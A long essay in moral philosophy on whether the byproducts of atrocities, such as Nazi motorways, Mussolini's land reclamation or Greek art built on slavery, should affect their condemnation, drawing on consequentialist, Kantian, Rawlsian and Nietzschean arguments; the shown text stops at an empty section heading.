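# Whether an Atrocity's Technological and Cultural Byproducts Bear on Its Moral Condemnation

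## What is being judged, and how benefits come from atrocities

Some regimes that committed atrocities also left behind things that others value, such as roads, drained farmland, rockets, medical findings and works of art. Moral philosophers disagree about whether such benefits should change how we judge the regimes or their crimes. An atrocity is a grave, large-scale wrong done to people, such as mass murder, enslavement or torture. A byproduct is a good that an atrocity, or the regime behind it, helped produce but that was not the wrongdoers' reason for acting. To condemn an act is to judge that it was seriously wrong and that those who did it are to blame, and often to say so.

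In everyday argument, people often raise the question by saying "but they built the motorways". The German television presenter Eva Herman lost her job in 2007 after appearing to praise the family values of the Nazi period. Derek Scally's *Taking on the two taboos* reports that she defended herself on a talk show that October by saying the Third Reich had built Autobahns "that we still drive on today", and that the host asked her to leave after other guests threatened to walk out. Her critics had already accused her of the "Hitler was terrible but" reasoning that far-right politicians use to play down Nazi crimes.

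The same month, a poll for the magazine *Stern* found that 25% of Germans thought National Socialism had good sides, while 70% said it did not. DW's *Was it all Bad?* (2007) said respondents had cited the motorways, low unemployment, low crime and strong families as examples. But in the wording that Ynetnews printed, the pollsters had put such examples in the question. The poll is therefore poor evidence of what people mean by the remark, though it is decent evidence that the remark appeals to many of them.

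Antonio Tajani, then president of the European Parliament, ran into the same trouble in March 2019. He told an Italian radio station that Mussolini had built roads, bridges and sports facilities and had reclaimed large areas of marsh, DW reported. He also listed grave mistakes, including the race laws and the declaration of war. New Vision's *Euro parliament head hails Mussolini's efforts* quoted his overall judgment: "Generally speaking I don't think his government action was positive. But things were done." The next day he apologised and, according to ANSA (2019), denied any intention to "justify or trivialize" the regime, although he had not explicitly justified it.

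A remark like his could be just a historical report. It could also mean that Mussolini deserves some credit, that his rule did Italy more good than people admit, or that the roads make his crimes less serious. Herman's "we still drive on" also hints that people who use a regime's works are in a poor position to condemn it. One can accept the historical report and reject all the other claims.

### Four objects of judgment

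An invented case helps to distinguish these claims. In a country with free elections and honest courts, the director of the health ministry secretly orders a trial of a dangerous vaccine on children in state orphanages. Forty of them die. The nurse who gives the injections has papers certifying that the vaccine is safe, and she has no reason to suspect that they are forged. Data from the trial lead to a better vaccine, which saves several thousand people.

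Most people would call the trial wrong, meaning that nobody ought to have done that to the children. That judgment is about the act, while blameworthiness is about the people who acted, and the director and the nurse differ in how blameworthy they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), most theorists think it appropriate to blame someone only if she has certain capacities for control, practical reasoning and moral understanding and exercised them at the time. Ignorance that is not her own fault seems to excuse her about as well as lack of control does, so the nurse is not to blame even though she took part in something terrible.

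The government also has a character, which shows in its aims, its methods and its treatment of people in its power over the years. One secret crime in one ministry need not make a government murderous, though a cover-up by the cabinet would count heavily against it. Someone can also judge that the resulting world, with several thousand more survivors, is better than the world in which the trial never took place. A person can hold all four verdicts without contradiction. Some moral theories tie the rightness of the act to the value of the outcome, but that link needs an argument.

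The line between wrongness and blameworthiness is harder to draw for real perpetrators. In *Distortions of Normativity*, Pauer-Studer and Velleman (2010) discuss the men who shot Jews in occupied Europe and regarded the killing as an onerous duty. Hannah Arendt had described Adolf Eichmann, a chief organiser of the deportations to the death camps, as a "new type of criminal" whose circumstances made it almost impossible for him to know that he was doing wrong. Pauer-Studer and Velleman think she exaggerated but was partly right. They argue that the perpetrators kept many ordinary moral principles but misapplied them, because their society had taught them to misdescribe the situations they faced. This account leaves room to argue about how much blame a particular policeman deserves, but no room to doubt that the shootings were wrong.

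People who condemn someone also usually express that judgment. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out in *The Nature and Significance of Blame* that someone can be blameworthy even when it is inappropriate for a particular critic to blame him, as when the critic is guilty of the same offence. So even if driving on an Autobahn disqualified a person from condemning the Nazis, Hitler would be no less guilty. Brink and Nelkin also count blaming the dead and blaming from afar among the central cases of blame, so people can still blame Mussolini eighty years later.

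### Four links between an atrocity and a benefit

The benefits in these arguments also come about in different ways. A good can have any of four links to an atrocity.

- The crime was the means to the benefit. Michael Walzer, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, held that early in the Second World War the Allies had to massacre German civilians from the air in order to avert a Nazi victory.
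- The benefit was an unintended byproduct of the crime. When the German occupiers cut off food to the western Netherlands in 1944, children with coeliac disease improved as bread ran out, which strengthened the Dutch paediatrician Willem Dicke's case that wheat was making them ill.
- The same regime produced the benefit by other means. Mussolini's government drained marshes for farmland while its police were locking up his opponents.
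- Later people made the benefit from what was left. Wernher von Braun designed the V-2 rockets that the Nazis fired at London and Antwerp, and afterwards, as The New Atlantis recounts, the Saturn V that took American astronauts to the Moon.

In Walzer's case the good was the reason for the killing, so it is not strictly a byproduct. The case belongs in the list because people who defend a regime by its achievements often talk as though every achievement came about that way. What they can argue depends on how the achievement is linked to the atrocity. If a government drains a marsh with paid labour and murders its opponents in a distant prison, the farmland may count in favour of its agricultural policy, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason for the murders.

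A regime's benefits can also contribute to its crimes. *Nazi pork and popularity*, published on VoxEU, compares votes against the Nazi regime in November 1933 and August 1934. Opposition fell by 1.5% on average in areas without road-building and by 2.4% where the Autobahn was under construction. The August 1934 vote endorsed Hitler's taking over the powers of president as well as chancellor. In teaching material from the University of Tartu, students consider whether such accomplishments helped the regime to do evil. The voting figures give some support to that suggestion, at least for the roads, and roads that help a dictator to consolidate his power are hard to count in his regime's favour.

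### Justification, excuse, compensation and redemption

Someone who answers an accusation by mentioning a benefit might be making any of several pleas. J. L. Austin distinguished two of them in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). A person who justifies an act admits doing it but argues that it was good, right or at least permissible. A person who excuses himself admits that the act was bad but denies that he was fully responsible for it. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the crash prevented something worse, while "There was a wasp" is an excuse. Similarly, a man accused of murder may try to justify the killing by saying it happened in battle, or excuse it by saying it was an accident.

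A later benefit seems like it could help justify an act, but not excuse it, because a road has no bearing on whether the official who signed a death warrant knew what he was signing. Yet "but they built the motorways" rarely sounds like a full justification. Austin noticed that "extenuation", "palliation" and "mitigation" are vaguer terms, somewhere between partial justification and partial excuse, and the remark seems to belong with them. Its vagueness may be part of its appeal, because the speaker can hint that the crimes count for less without saying why.

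In Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, Lady Carbury is asked whether she would do evil to produce good, and answers, "I do not call it doing evil". She thinks a large enough benefit removes the wrong. Others who think a great good called for a terrible act refuse to call the act justified in the ordinary sense. Walzer's position, which philosophers call dirty hands, is that a leader facing catastrophe may have to kill innocent people and that doing so remains gravely immoral. Critics such as Kai Nielsen find this confused and say the leader simply ought to choose the lesser evil.

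Compensation makes up for a harm, in whole or in part, to the person who suffered it. A driver who dents a parked car and pays for the repair has compensated the owner, but the payment does not make the careless driving permissible. In this strict sense, compensation has to reach the victim, or perhaps the victim's heirs. This is a problem when the victim is dead and strangers enjoy the benefit. People also use the word loosely, to mean only that a gain is as large as a loss.

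Redemption is the vaguest of these ideas and probably has the strongest emotional pull. People who say that a later good redeems an earlier evil mean that the evil is no longer a mere waste, because it has become part of a story with something worthwhile in it. Parents whose daughter was killed by a drunk driver may found a road-safety charity and feel that her death has come to mean something, without thinking any better of the driver.

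### Consequences, duties and side effects

Whether a benefit can ever justify an atrocity depends in large part on what makes acts right or wrong. Consequentialist views hold that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of consequences. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. In a standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* calls Transplant, five patients will each die without a new organ, and a healthy sixth person is in the hospital for routine tests. A surgeon could save the five by secretly killing the sixth. If only the number of lives mattered, the surgeon ought to operate. A deontologist can agree that five survivors are a better outcome than one and still hold that the surgeon must not kill the sixth person.

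Consequentialists disagree about which consequences count. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If an act's actual consequences determine whether it is wrong, Alice acted wrongly, though some who accept this call it blameless wrongdoing, since she could not have known. If its expected consequences determine this, meaning those that were likely or foreseeable when she acted, she did nothing wrong. Nobody who cut off food to Dutch cities could have foreseen that a finding about coeliac disease would be a byproduct, so the finding enters the moral assessment of the blockade, however slightly, only on the actual-consequences view.

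The doctrine of double effect belongs to the deontological side of the argument. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual pair of cases is a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die, and a terror bomber, who kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. Defenders of the doctrine permit only the tactical bombing. One traditional version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, sets four conditions:

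1. The act itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if he could get the good effect without it.
3. The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to "compensate" for the bad one.

In the fourth condition the word "compensate" has its loose sense, since the people who gain may not be the people who suffer.

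The doctrine of double effect is easily misapplied to the byproducts of atrocities. It concerns harm that is a side effect of pursuing something good, whereas a beneficial byproduct is a side effect of pursuing an aim that was often vile. The doctrine does not permit the harm in such a case, because the agent intended the harm from the start.

Forced labour raises a subtler problem, because the commander of a labour camp might object that he never intended anyone's death and needed his workers alive. Warren Quinn proposed a version of the doctrine that avoids this objection. It applies when an agent deliberately involves people in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed as a result, even if the harm itself is of no use to him. Quinn did not treat such acts as absolutely forbidden, but he thought they needed a greater offsetting benefit to be justified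 than acts that harm people the agent is not using.

### The canal case

An invented case is useful here because historical figures are seldom precise. A regime forces prisoners to dig a canal and works 20,000 of them to death. Once open, the canal prevents 500 famine deaths a year for 50 years, saving 25,000 other people. The number saved equals the number killed after 40 years and exceeds it by 5,000 after 50.

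The figure of 500 a year comes from comparing the country with a canal to the same country without one. The facts given do not show whether the country would have had a canal anyway, dug later or by paid workers. They also do not show why the regime wanted the canal or whether anyone at the time expected it to prevent a famine.

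## The view that every consequence counts

Suppose a drought comes twelve years after the canal opens. Barges bring grain to a village on its bank, saving a girl who would otherwise have starved. Her life matters as much as the life of a prisoner who died digging the canal, and the case for weighing benefits against crimes starts from that equality. Someone who counts the dead prisoners but not the girl treats her survival as worth nothing, which is hard to justify.

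Leaving out benefits also looks biased, because hardly anyone leaves out remote harms. If the canal had spread cholera and killed 25,000 people over fifty years, the regime's critics would add those deaths to its record, even if no one had intended them. It seems only fair to treat prevented deaths the same way.

People also weigh lives against lives in ordinary policy. A government that orders a long railway tunnel can predict that a few workers will die building it. Health ministries approve vaccines that very rarely cause a fatal reaction, because the vaccines prevent many more deaths. Consequentialists see no reason to stop weighing when a policy is brutal. They count the brutality as suffering, perhaps as the largest item in the sum. Their opponents reply that the prisoners had a right not to be worked to death, whatever the sum comes to.

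### Two ways to do the canal sum

The canal caused 20,000 deaths and prevented 25,000. Someone who compares only those two figures has to say that digging it was better than not digging it, because it saved a net 5,000 lives.

That result depends heavily on luck. If an enemy air force destroyed the canal in its twentieth year, the canal would have prevented only 10,000 deaths, 10,000 fewer than the project caused. On this view, the raid would change the commander's act from right to wrong, even though he gave the same orders for the same reasons and the same prisoners died.

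Judging by expected consequences gives a steadier verdict. Suppose that when the digging began, the canal had a 10 per cent chance of working on the available evidence, while the deaths of the 20,000 workers were practically certain. A working canal would save 25,000 lives, so the expected benefit was 2,500 lives, against 20,000 lost. The order was therefore terrible when the commander gave it, and the canal's later success does not change that, any more than a drunk driver's safe arrival shows that he was right to drive. The expected benefit would have equalled the loss only if the canal had an 80 per cent chance of working.

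In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) describes a psychopath who considers wiring a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads will kill billions of people. If he did it, billions might die, but it is not true that they would. Judging the plan solely by what would happen therefore misses what is wrong with it, which is the chance of billions of deaths.

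Expected value also has a weakness, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a low chance of achieving it. If the commander had expected a working canal to save 250,000 people, a 10 per cent chance of success would have been worth 25,000 lives, and digging would have had the higher expected value.

### Why most consequentialists condemn real atrocities

Even so, most consequentialists condemn the atrocities of history, and they can do so without changing their theory. In Torbjörn Tännsjö's statement of utilitarianism, which Hájek quotes, an act is right only if no alternative would have produced a greater total of welfare. It is therefore not enough that building the canal produced more welfare than not building it would have. If the regime could have fed its workers properly and finished a year later, working them to death was wrong on consequentialist grounds, even with the surplus of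 5,000. For most real atrocities a better alternative is easy to name, since the killers could have refrained.

The canal sum also leaves out harms other than death, including what the prisoners went through before they died, the grief of their families, and the fear of everyone who might be arrested next. Officials who have learned to use up prisoners on one project are likely to do it again on another. These harms could easily outweigh a surplus of 5,000 lives.

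Real benefits are also seldom as large as the canal's. The Dutch famine led to a valuable finding about coeliac disease, but the harm done by the blockade was vastly out of proportion to it. No reasonable estimate of the Autobahn's value as a road network comes close to outweighing the murder of six million Jews, and the murders did nothing to build it.

A consequentialist can condemn Hitler or Stalin as firmly as anyone else, but she cannot say that no possible benefit would have changed her mind. Many people find that disturbing. She may answer that she is not tempted to excuse any actual atrocity, and that intuitions about invented cases are a poor guide because such cases leave out most of what makes real atrocities so bad. That is a fair point about the history, but she is still committed to approving the killing in a case where the benefits did outweigh the harms.

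### Praise and blame as acts

Condemning something aloud is also an act with its own effects. In his *Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that people need the "double stimulus of praise and blame" from others to do their duty as well as they can, so it is useful to keep admiring conduct that is better than average, even when it falls short of the ideal. He also advised utilitarians to consider mainly whether their praise will be useful, and only secondarily whether the quality they are praising is useful.

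The distinction matters whenever someone proposes to credit a regime for its achievements. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Should Rhodes stay or should he go?* contains a hypothetical in which the mayor of Hitler's birthplace unveils a statue of him and gives a speech that admits his immoral deeds but honours the motorways and the progress in rocketry. A consequentialist could agree that motorways are useful and still think the statue is a terrible idea, because of what it would encourage and whom it would frighten.

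Blame works the same way. Suppose a consequentialist concludes that the canal, by luck, did more good than harm. She still has strong reason to condemn the commander, because other rulers may imitate him and most of them will not be lucky. She also has reason to condemn a crime more loudly where it still has admirers. If a quarter of Germans could find good sides to National Socialism in 2007, as the *Stern* poll suggested, condemning it was still of some use. Condemning the massacres of the Assyrian kings is much less useful, although the massacres were no less wrong.

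Sidgwick accepted that it can be right to do, and to recommend in private, something that would be wrong to advocate in public. On that view, a historian might privately think the canal was worth it while denouncing it in every lecture. A survivor of the camps who found this out would feel deceived, and I think most people would agree that she had been.

Sidgwick's point also applies only to expressing condemnation, not to the judgment expressed. The usefulness of calling an act wrong can be a reason to do so, but it cannot show that the judgment is true. If the act was right by the consequentialist's own standard, the benefits of denouncing it do not make it wrong.

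### Atrocity as the price of progress

The canal's engineers had a one-in-ten chance of success. Some philosophies of history imply that a good outcome is much more likely than that, because on these views history as a whole is moving toward something good and its catastrophes are part of how it gets there.

In his Berlin lectures on the philosophy of history in the 1820s, Hegel described history as a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples and the wisdom of states were sacrificed. An honest summary of these misfortunes, he said, produces a despair that "no positive developments can remedy". People cope by telling themselves that fate decreed it all, and then return to their private concerns. Hegel instead asked what final purpose such enormous sacrifices had served. His answer was the growth of freedom, and of people's awareness that they are free. He looked to the outcome for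 the meaning of the suffering, though he was not a consequentialist in the usual sense, because he was not adding up lives saved and lost.

Karl Marx applied a similar idea to India in two articles for the *New-York Daily Tribune* in 1853. In "The British Rule in India" he described how British trade had ruined Indian weavers and broken up village communities. He found this sickening and thought England had acted from the vilest motives, but he also thought the old villages had supported despotism and caste. He wrote that if mankind could not fulfil its destiny without a social revolution in Asia, then England, whatever its crimes, was "the unconscious tool of history" in bringing one about.

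Marx's sentence is conditional, and in it he still calls the crimes crimes. In the second article, "The Future Results of British Rule in India", he expected railways to bring modern industry, but he thought Indians would not benefit until British workers had taken power at home or Indians had thrown off British rule. So he credited the empire with a historical role without saying that its conduct was permissible.

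The historian Eric Hobsbawm went further in 1994, when Michael Ignatieff interviewed him for BBC 2. Hobsbawm had joined the Communist Party in 1936 and stayed in it for more than half a century. Herman, who produced the programme, prints the main part of the exchange in *The Silences of Eric Hobsbawm*. Ignatieff asked whether knowing in 1934 that millions were dying in the Soviet Union would have made a difference to Hobsbawm's commitment. "Probably not," Hobsbawm answered, because in an age of mass murder he would still have supported a cause that offered even a chance of "a new world being born in great suffering". He called the sacrifices "excessive by almost any standard", but said he thought so because the Soviet Union had turned out not to be the beginning of the world revolution. He added, "Had it been, I'm not sure." Hobsbawm said yes when Ignatieff then asked whether the loss of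 fifteen or twenty million people might have been justified "had the radiant tomorrow actually been created".

People often quote the exchange in shortened form. West's *Why do we indulge the crimes of the Left?* stops before Ignatieff's last question, and so omits both the "yes" and the "I'm not sure". Samizdata's *The face of the enemy* (2003), a post by a blogger who found the interview appalling, gives a fuller transcript. In it, Hobsbawm warns that "Probably not" was "not the answer of a historian" and says that the sacrifices were "probably only marginally worthwhile".

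Hobsbawm's "yes" was conditional on a communist utopia that never came. Herman reports that Hobsbawm's biographer Richard Evans defends the statement as hypothetical and not about what had actually happened. This is correct about the "yes" but not about "Probably not", where Hobsbawm was saying that in 1934 the cause would have deserved his support even with millions dying and only a chance of success. He judged the past by its actual results when he called the sacrifices excessive, but defended his younger self on the basis of the cause's prospects at the time.

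If the chance of utopia was one per cent, the benefit would have to be worth 1.5 billion lives to outweigh fifteen million deaths. A believer who expected communism to reach everyone on earth and last for centuries might well have thought it worth more. Massie makes a related point in Hobsbawm's favour in *Eric Hobsbawm and the Fatal Appeal of Revolution*. He asks what sacrifice would be acceptable for a radiant future enjoyed by all, and admits that he does not know his own answer. He also sees that because the new Jerusalem is never finished, giving up comes to seem like a betrayal of everyone who has already died for it.

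Hobsbawm gave a similar answer on the radio programme *Desert Island Discs* in 1995, and compared the sacrifice to the lives lost in defeating Hitler. In *No Apologies*, Gray rejects the comparison because the war against Hitler met a mortal threat and had an achievable goal. Gray also observes that Hobsbawm had long since given up the Marxist belief that history leads to communism. That seems to me the most damaging criticism.

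Without that belief, the radiant future is not guaranteed, and the revolutionary, like the canal commander, needs an honest estimate of his chances. According to Prospect's *A Tory communist*, Hobsbawm thought by the time of his memoirs that the communist project had been "bound to fail".

The Soviet Union produced one large benefit that did not depend on achieving utopia. In *The Squandered Century*, a review of Hobsbawm's history of the twentieth century, Genovese argues that Stalin's forced industrialisation prepared the country for victory in the Second World War. Perhaps Hobsbawm meant something like this by "marginally worthwhile". But Genovese, who had supported the Soviet bloc, also faults Stalin for solving every problem in the most brutal way. If he is right, a consequentialist can credit the factories with helping to defeat Hitler and still condemn every death that building them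 did not require.

### The bandit who spared Hitler's ancestor

All these sums stop somewhere, as the canal's does after fifty years, although its effects continue. James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on this fact in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He used a story that a reader's letter in Craig's *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (2015) retells. In southern Germany, around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's one act of mercy led to the Holocaust. Sparing her may still have been for the best, because if he had killed her, a chain of revenge and remarriage might have produced Malcolm the Truly Appalling, who would have conquered the world and committed even worse crimes.

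MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) apply the argument to real atrocities. Killing people changes who is born later, and those changes multiply over generations, so the foreseeable effects of a mass killing are a tiny part of its actual effects. If rightness depends on actual effects, hardly anyone can know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But everyone does know that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

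Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we can't assume an act's distant effects will fade or that the good and bad ones will cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. If each effect saved or ended one life with equal probability, the average size of the net gain or loss would grow with the square root of the number of effects. It would be about 80 lives after 10,000 effects and about 5,000, the canal's whole surplus, after 40 million. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

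Hindsight does not help much. *Cluelessness* points out that a later judge has seen some of what followed an act but not what would have followed the alternative, and that most of the effects are still to come. Hájek thinks the problem is more than ignorance. If someone had acted differently, countless chance events would have followed, and he thinks there is no truth about how they would all have turned out.

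A consequentialist can respond by judging an act by its expected value, given the evidence available at the time. Effects that were equally likely either way can then be set aside. Sparing a villager might lead to a tyrant, but killing her is just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel in the expectation, even though their actual effects would not. What remains is the foreseeable difference of whether she lives or dies. Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If all anyone knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller one when the options are all the colours. Greaves accepts this but replies that some restricted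 version must be sound, since people rightly use one for coin tosses and in interpreting medical trials.

Her reply works well for the bandit and also answers the argument about Hitler. Nobody in 1941 had reason to think that murdering millions of Jews would prevent some greater evil in the distant future, while the murders were certain. The MIT notes add that a life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

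The reply still leaves us ignorant of how an atrocity turned out on balance. That ignorance is at least as much a problem for the regime's apologist as for its critic. Someone who says that the canal was worth it in the end claims to know what Greaves thinks nobody can know. The critic can appeal instead to the evidence available at the time, but the apologist often cannot, because a byproduct that nobody foresaw was not part of that evidence.

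Greaves herself identifies a harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect large long-term benefits from an act, different reasons to expect large long-term harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Her examples include the decision to go to war. The canal might enrich a vicious regime and keep it in power for another generation, or it might create a merchant class that eventually forces elections. These possibilities are not symmetrical, so we cannot use indifference to cancel them out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks.

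Greaves does not settle the problem. In one option she considers, each person adopts the probabilities that seem most reasonable and acts on them, so two careful people may disagree about the canal. They are much less likely to disagree about the Holocaust, because nobody has a serious argument that its long-term benefits would be large. Expected value therefore supports a firm condemnation of killing that served no useful end, but the condemnation is less secure where the killers had some real evidence that a great good would follow.

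## The view that benefits cannot justify violating rights

Suppose the canal's engineers had been certain of success, and every expert who saw the plans agreed that it would save 25,000 people. A prisoner on his way to the diggings could still object that his life was not the commander's to spend. Deontologists think this objection is just as good as it would have been if the canal were useless. Their argument has three steps:

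1. Each prisoner had a claim against being enslaved and worked to death. Everyone else owed it to him not to do that.
2. A benefit to other people does not answer his claim. He had not agreed to die for them, and he did not owe them his life.
3. If a certain and immediate benefit would not have answered his claim, a benefit that arrives twelve years after his death does not answer it either. The wrong stays where it was, however many people eat the grain.

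Hardly anyone disputes that the prisoner had a claim, but consequentialists deny that it should count for more than the claim of the girl who would have starved without the canal. The usual answer is that the prisoner's claim is not to be killed, while the girl's is to be helped. She may have a strong claim to the government's grain and her neighbours' time, but not to a stranger's life, just as the five patients in Transplant have no claim to the sixth person's organs. Someone who thinks that killing is no worse than letting die will reject this answer, and much of the dispute between consequentialists and their opponents is about whether killing is worse.

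Deontologists also have to explain why a government may build a railway tunnel when it knows that a few workers will die. Part of the explanation is that people can waive their own claims. The tunnel workers took the job for the wages, roughly knew the risks and could leave. A vaccine that very rarely kills has a different justification: each person who takes it is safer, on the evidence, than he would be without it. The health ministry can therefore defend its policy to every one of them, while the commander can offer his prisoners no comparable defense.

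Deontologists can still consider consequences. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the American philosopher John Rawls wrote that a moral doctrine that ignored them "would simply be irrational, crazy". Deontologists deny only that the girl's survival made the commander's act permissible.

### Kant on using people

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known reason for denying that benefits can justify violating rights. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he said that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to drive for reasons of her own. One of Kant's tests is whether the other person could possibly agree to how he is being treated. The canal project depended on not asking the prisoners, and the commander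 treated them much like tools, replacing those who could no longer work.

Kant also distinguished between price and dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, but a person has a dignity that has no equivalent. If that is right, the 25,000 survivors in the canal example cannot make up for the 20,000 dead, because they are different people. A Kantian can still send a lifeboat to the larger of two groups, because doing so does not use anyone as a means.

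In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant rejected an argument that Europeans had used to defend the violent seizure of land overseas. They said it served the good of the world because it would civilise the inhabitants, and convicts sent to places like Australia might improve there. Kant replied that these purposes could not remove "the stain of injustice" from the means. He also considered the objection that the whole earth might still be lawless if everyone had been so scrupulous about using force to found states. He did not dispute this historical claim, but said it did not change the requirements of right.

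Kant came to this view late. Kleingeld (2014), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, shows that he defended European colonialism until the early 1790s. In lectures he probably gave in 1782, he argued from benefits himself, saying that India would be happier under a European sovereign. Ten years later he told students that the number of enslaved Africans on a sugar island was the "proper standard of wealth". Kleingeld thinks Kant then changed his mind about race as well as empire. Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, argues that he never became a racial egalitarian.

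On either account, Kant published his ban on using people as mere means while he was defending colonial slavery. This shows how little the ban protects people whom Kant did not regard as full persons, though it does not refute the ban. The policemen whom Pauer-Studer and Velleman discuss also held respectable principles but misapplied them.

### Separate lives

Rawls tried to explain why adding up gains and losses seems reasonable. A woman who has a painful operation now to gain ten healthy years makes a sensible trade, because she gets the ten years. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as though everyone in it were one person. But the prisoners on the canal get nothing in return for their suffering. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and philosophers now call his point the separateness of persons.

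Rawls tested principles of justice by asking which ones people would choose if none of them knew their place in society, their talents or their religion. He thought they would insist on equal basic liberties. He argued that someone who might turn out to be a prisoner has no reason to accept a lasting loss just to increase other people's total satisfaction.

The canal case challenges this argument. If the only people affected were the 20,000 prisoners and the 25,000 villagers, and each chooser had an equal chance of being any of them, he would have a 44 per cent chance of dying if the canal were built and a 56 per cent chance if it were not. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who don't know who they will be should maximise their expected welfare, and such people might well vote for the canal. Rawls denied that they would gamble with their liberty. He also designed the test for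 choosing the basic institutions of a just society, where nobody has to choose between a labour camp and a famine.

He also made a stronger claim, that interests which require injustice "have no value". His example is a man who enjoys seeing others have less liberty than he does. The man's enjoyment plausibly counts for nothing, but it is much less plausible that a villager's interest in eating counts for nothing. The claim is easier to accept if it means that her interest in food is as important as anyone's but gives her no right to have other people enslaved to provide it.

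Robert Nozick, who agreed with Rawls about little else in politics, based *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on the separateness of persons. He argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. If armed gangs would otherwise have murdered the villagers for their grain in each famine year, the canal would prevent 25,000 murders instead of 25,000 deaths from hunger, and the total number of rights violations would fall. Nozick's constraint would still forbid the commander to work the prisoners to death, because it concerns what he does to them and not the total number of violations.

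Nozick's reason is that there are only individual people, each with one life, and no larger social being that makes sacrifices for its own later good. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2022) links this to his idea that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, which a labour camp prevents them from doing. Nozick also thought that what people may not do to one another limits what they may do through a state. An order from the ministry therefore doesn't permit the commander to do anything he could not permissibly do as a private slave-driver.

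### Greek slavery and Greek art

The canal at least saves lives, but people who defend a civilisation often point to its temples and poems instead. The classic example is ancient Greece, where many of the workers were slaves. Friedrich Nietzsche defended accepting slavery for the sake of such culture in *The Greek State*, an essay he wrote in 1871–72 and left unpublished.

He argued that existence has no value in itself, so the work of staying alive has no dignity. In his view, art redeems existence, but nobody can be an artist while fighting for survival. Most people must therefore do more work than their own needs require, so that a few can be free of it. He concluded that "slavery belongs to the essence of a culture". He considered talk of the dignity of man a comforting lie, because he thought a person has dignity only as "a tool of genius".

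Nietzsche was open about the cruelty. He compared culture to a victor dripping with blood who drags his slaves behind his chariot, and he said that the misery of people who toil "has to be increased" for a small number of "Olympian men". He imagined the Greek state called before eternal justice to answer for its wars. The state leads in Greek society, a woman as beautiful as Helen of Troy, and Nietzsche asks what grey-bearded judge would condemn the state. This is an unusually frank statement of the idea that a splendid result can acquit the people who brought it about.

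Church (2024), in *Nietzsche's Early Perfectionism*, instead reads the essay as a criticism of liberal culture that leaves room for modern alternatives to slavery, though he admits that the essay's endorsement of slavery looks emphatic.

One serious weakness of Nietzsche's argument is that he used "slavery" so broadly that it covered modern wage workers, whom he considered slaves too timid to use the word. Culture probably does need some slavery in the broad sense of toil that gives someone else leisure, but that doesn't justify buying and selling people or sending them down the silver mines near Athens.

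The other weakness is that his argument depends almost entirely on denying human dignity. If slaves have no moral claims, there is nothing for art to outweigh. He based this denial on the worthlessness of existence, yet he also said that art only makes existence *seem* valuable. It is unclear why anyone should be enslaved to sustain that illusion.

In section 50 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls examines perfectionism, the view that society should promote human excellence in art, science and culture. The strict form, which he associates with Nietzsche, makes excellence the only standard, while the moderate form treats it as one consideration among several. Rawls says that anyone who thinks Greek philosophy, science and art justified slavery holds a "highly perfectionist" view, because it lets excellence override the strong claims of liberty.

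His reply returns to the people choosing principles without knowing their own position. They know they may have religious or cultural aims they could not bear to give up, but they do not know which, and they share no standard of excellence. They would therefore refuse to let the state maximise excellence, because they might lose their freedom for the sake of somebody else's idea of excellence. People who love sculpture may still pay for it together, but they may not force others to contribute on the ground that sculpture is worth more than what those others care about.

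Rawls thinks it is often beyond question that one person's work is better than another's. So someone can believe that nobody has written better tragedies than Sophocles and still deny that this gave any Athenian a right to own slaves. Rawls also admits that it is not easy to argue against moderate perfectionism, which might lead a government to spend some money on opera even when the same money would give more pleasure as tax cuts. Spending money this way is nothing like what slave-owners did.

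Nietzsche would not have accepted the reply, because Rawls starts from the equal moral standing that Nietzsche rejected. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a slave and a sculptor have equal claims to their own lives. Most people today think they do, and Nietzsche's essay gives them little reason to change their minds.

Rawls's example assumes that slavery was necessary for the Greeks' achievements. This assumption gives the defender the strongest case, because if the Greeks could have written their tragedies without slaves, even a strict perfectionist would have no reason to approve of Greek slavery. Rawls's own objection does not depend on it, because people choosing principles would refuse to be enslaved for the sake of art whether or not the art required slavery. A critic can therefore condemn Greek slavery without first settling what it contributed, which a defender would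 have to do.

### Making amends

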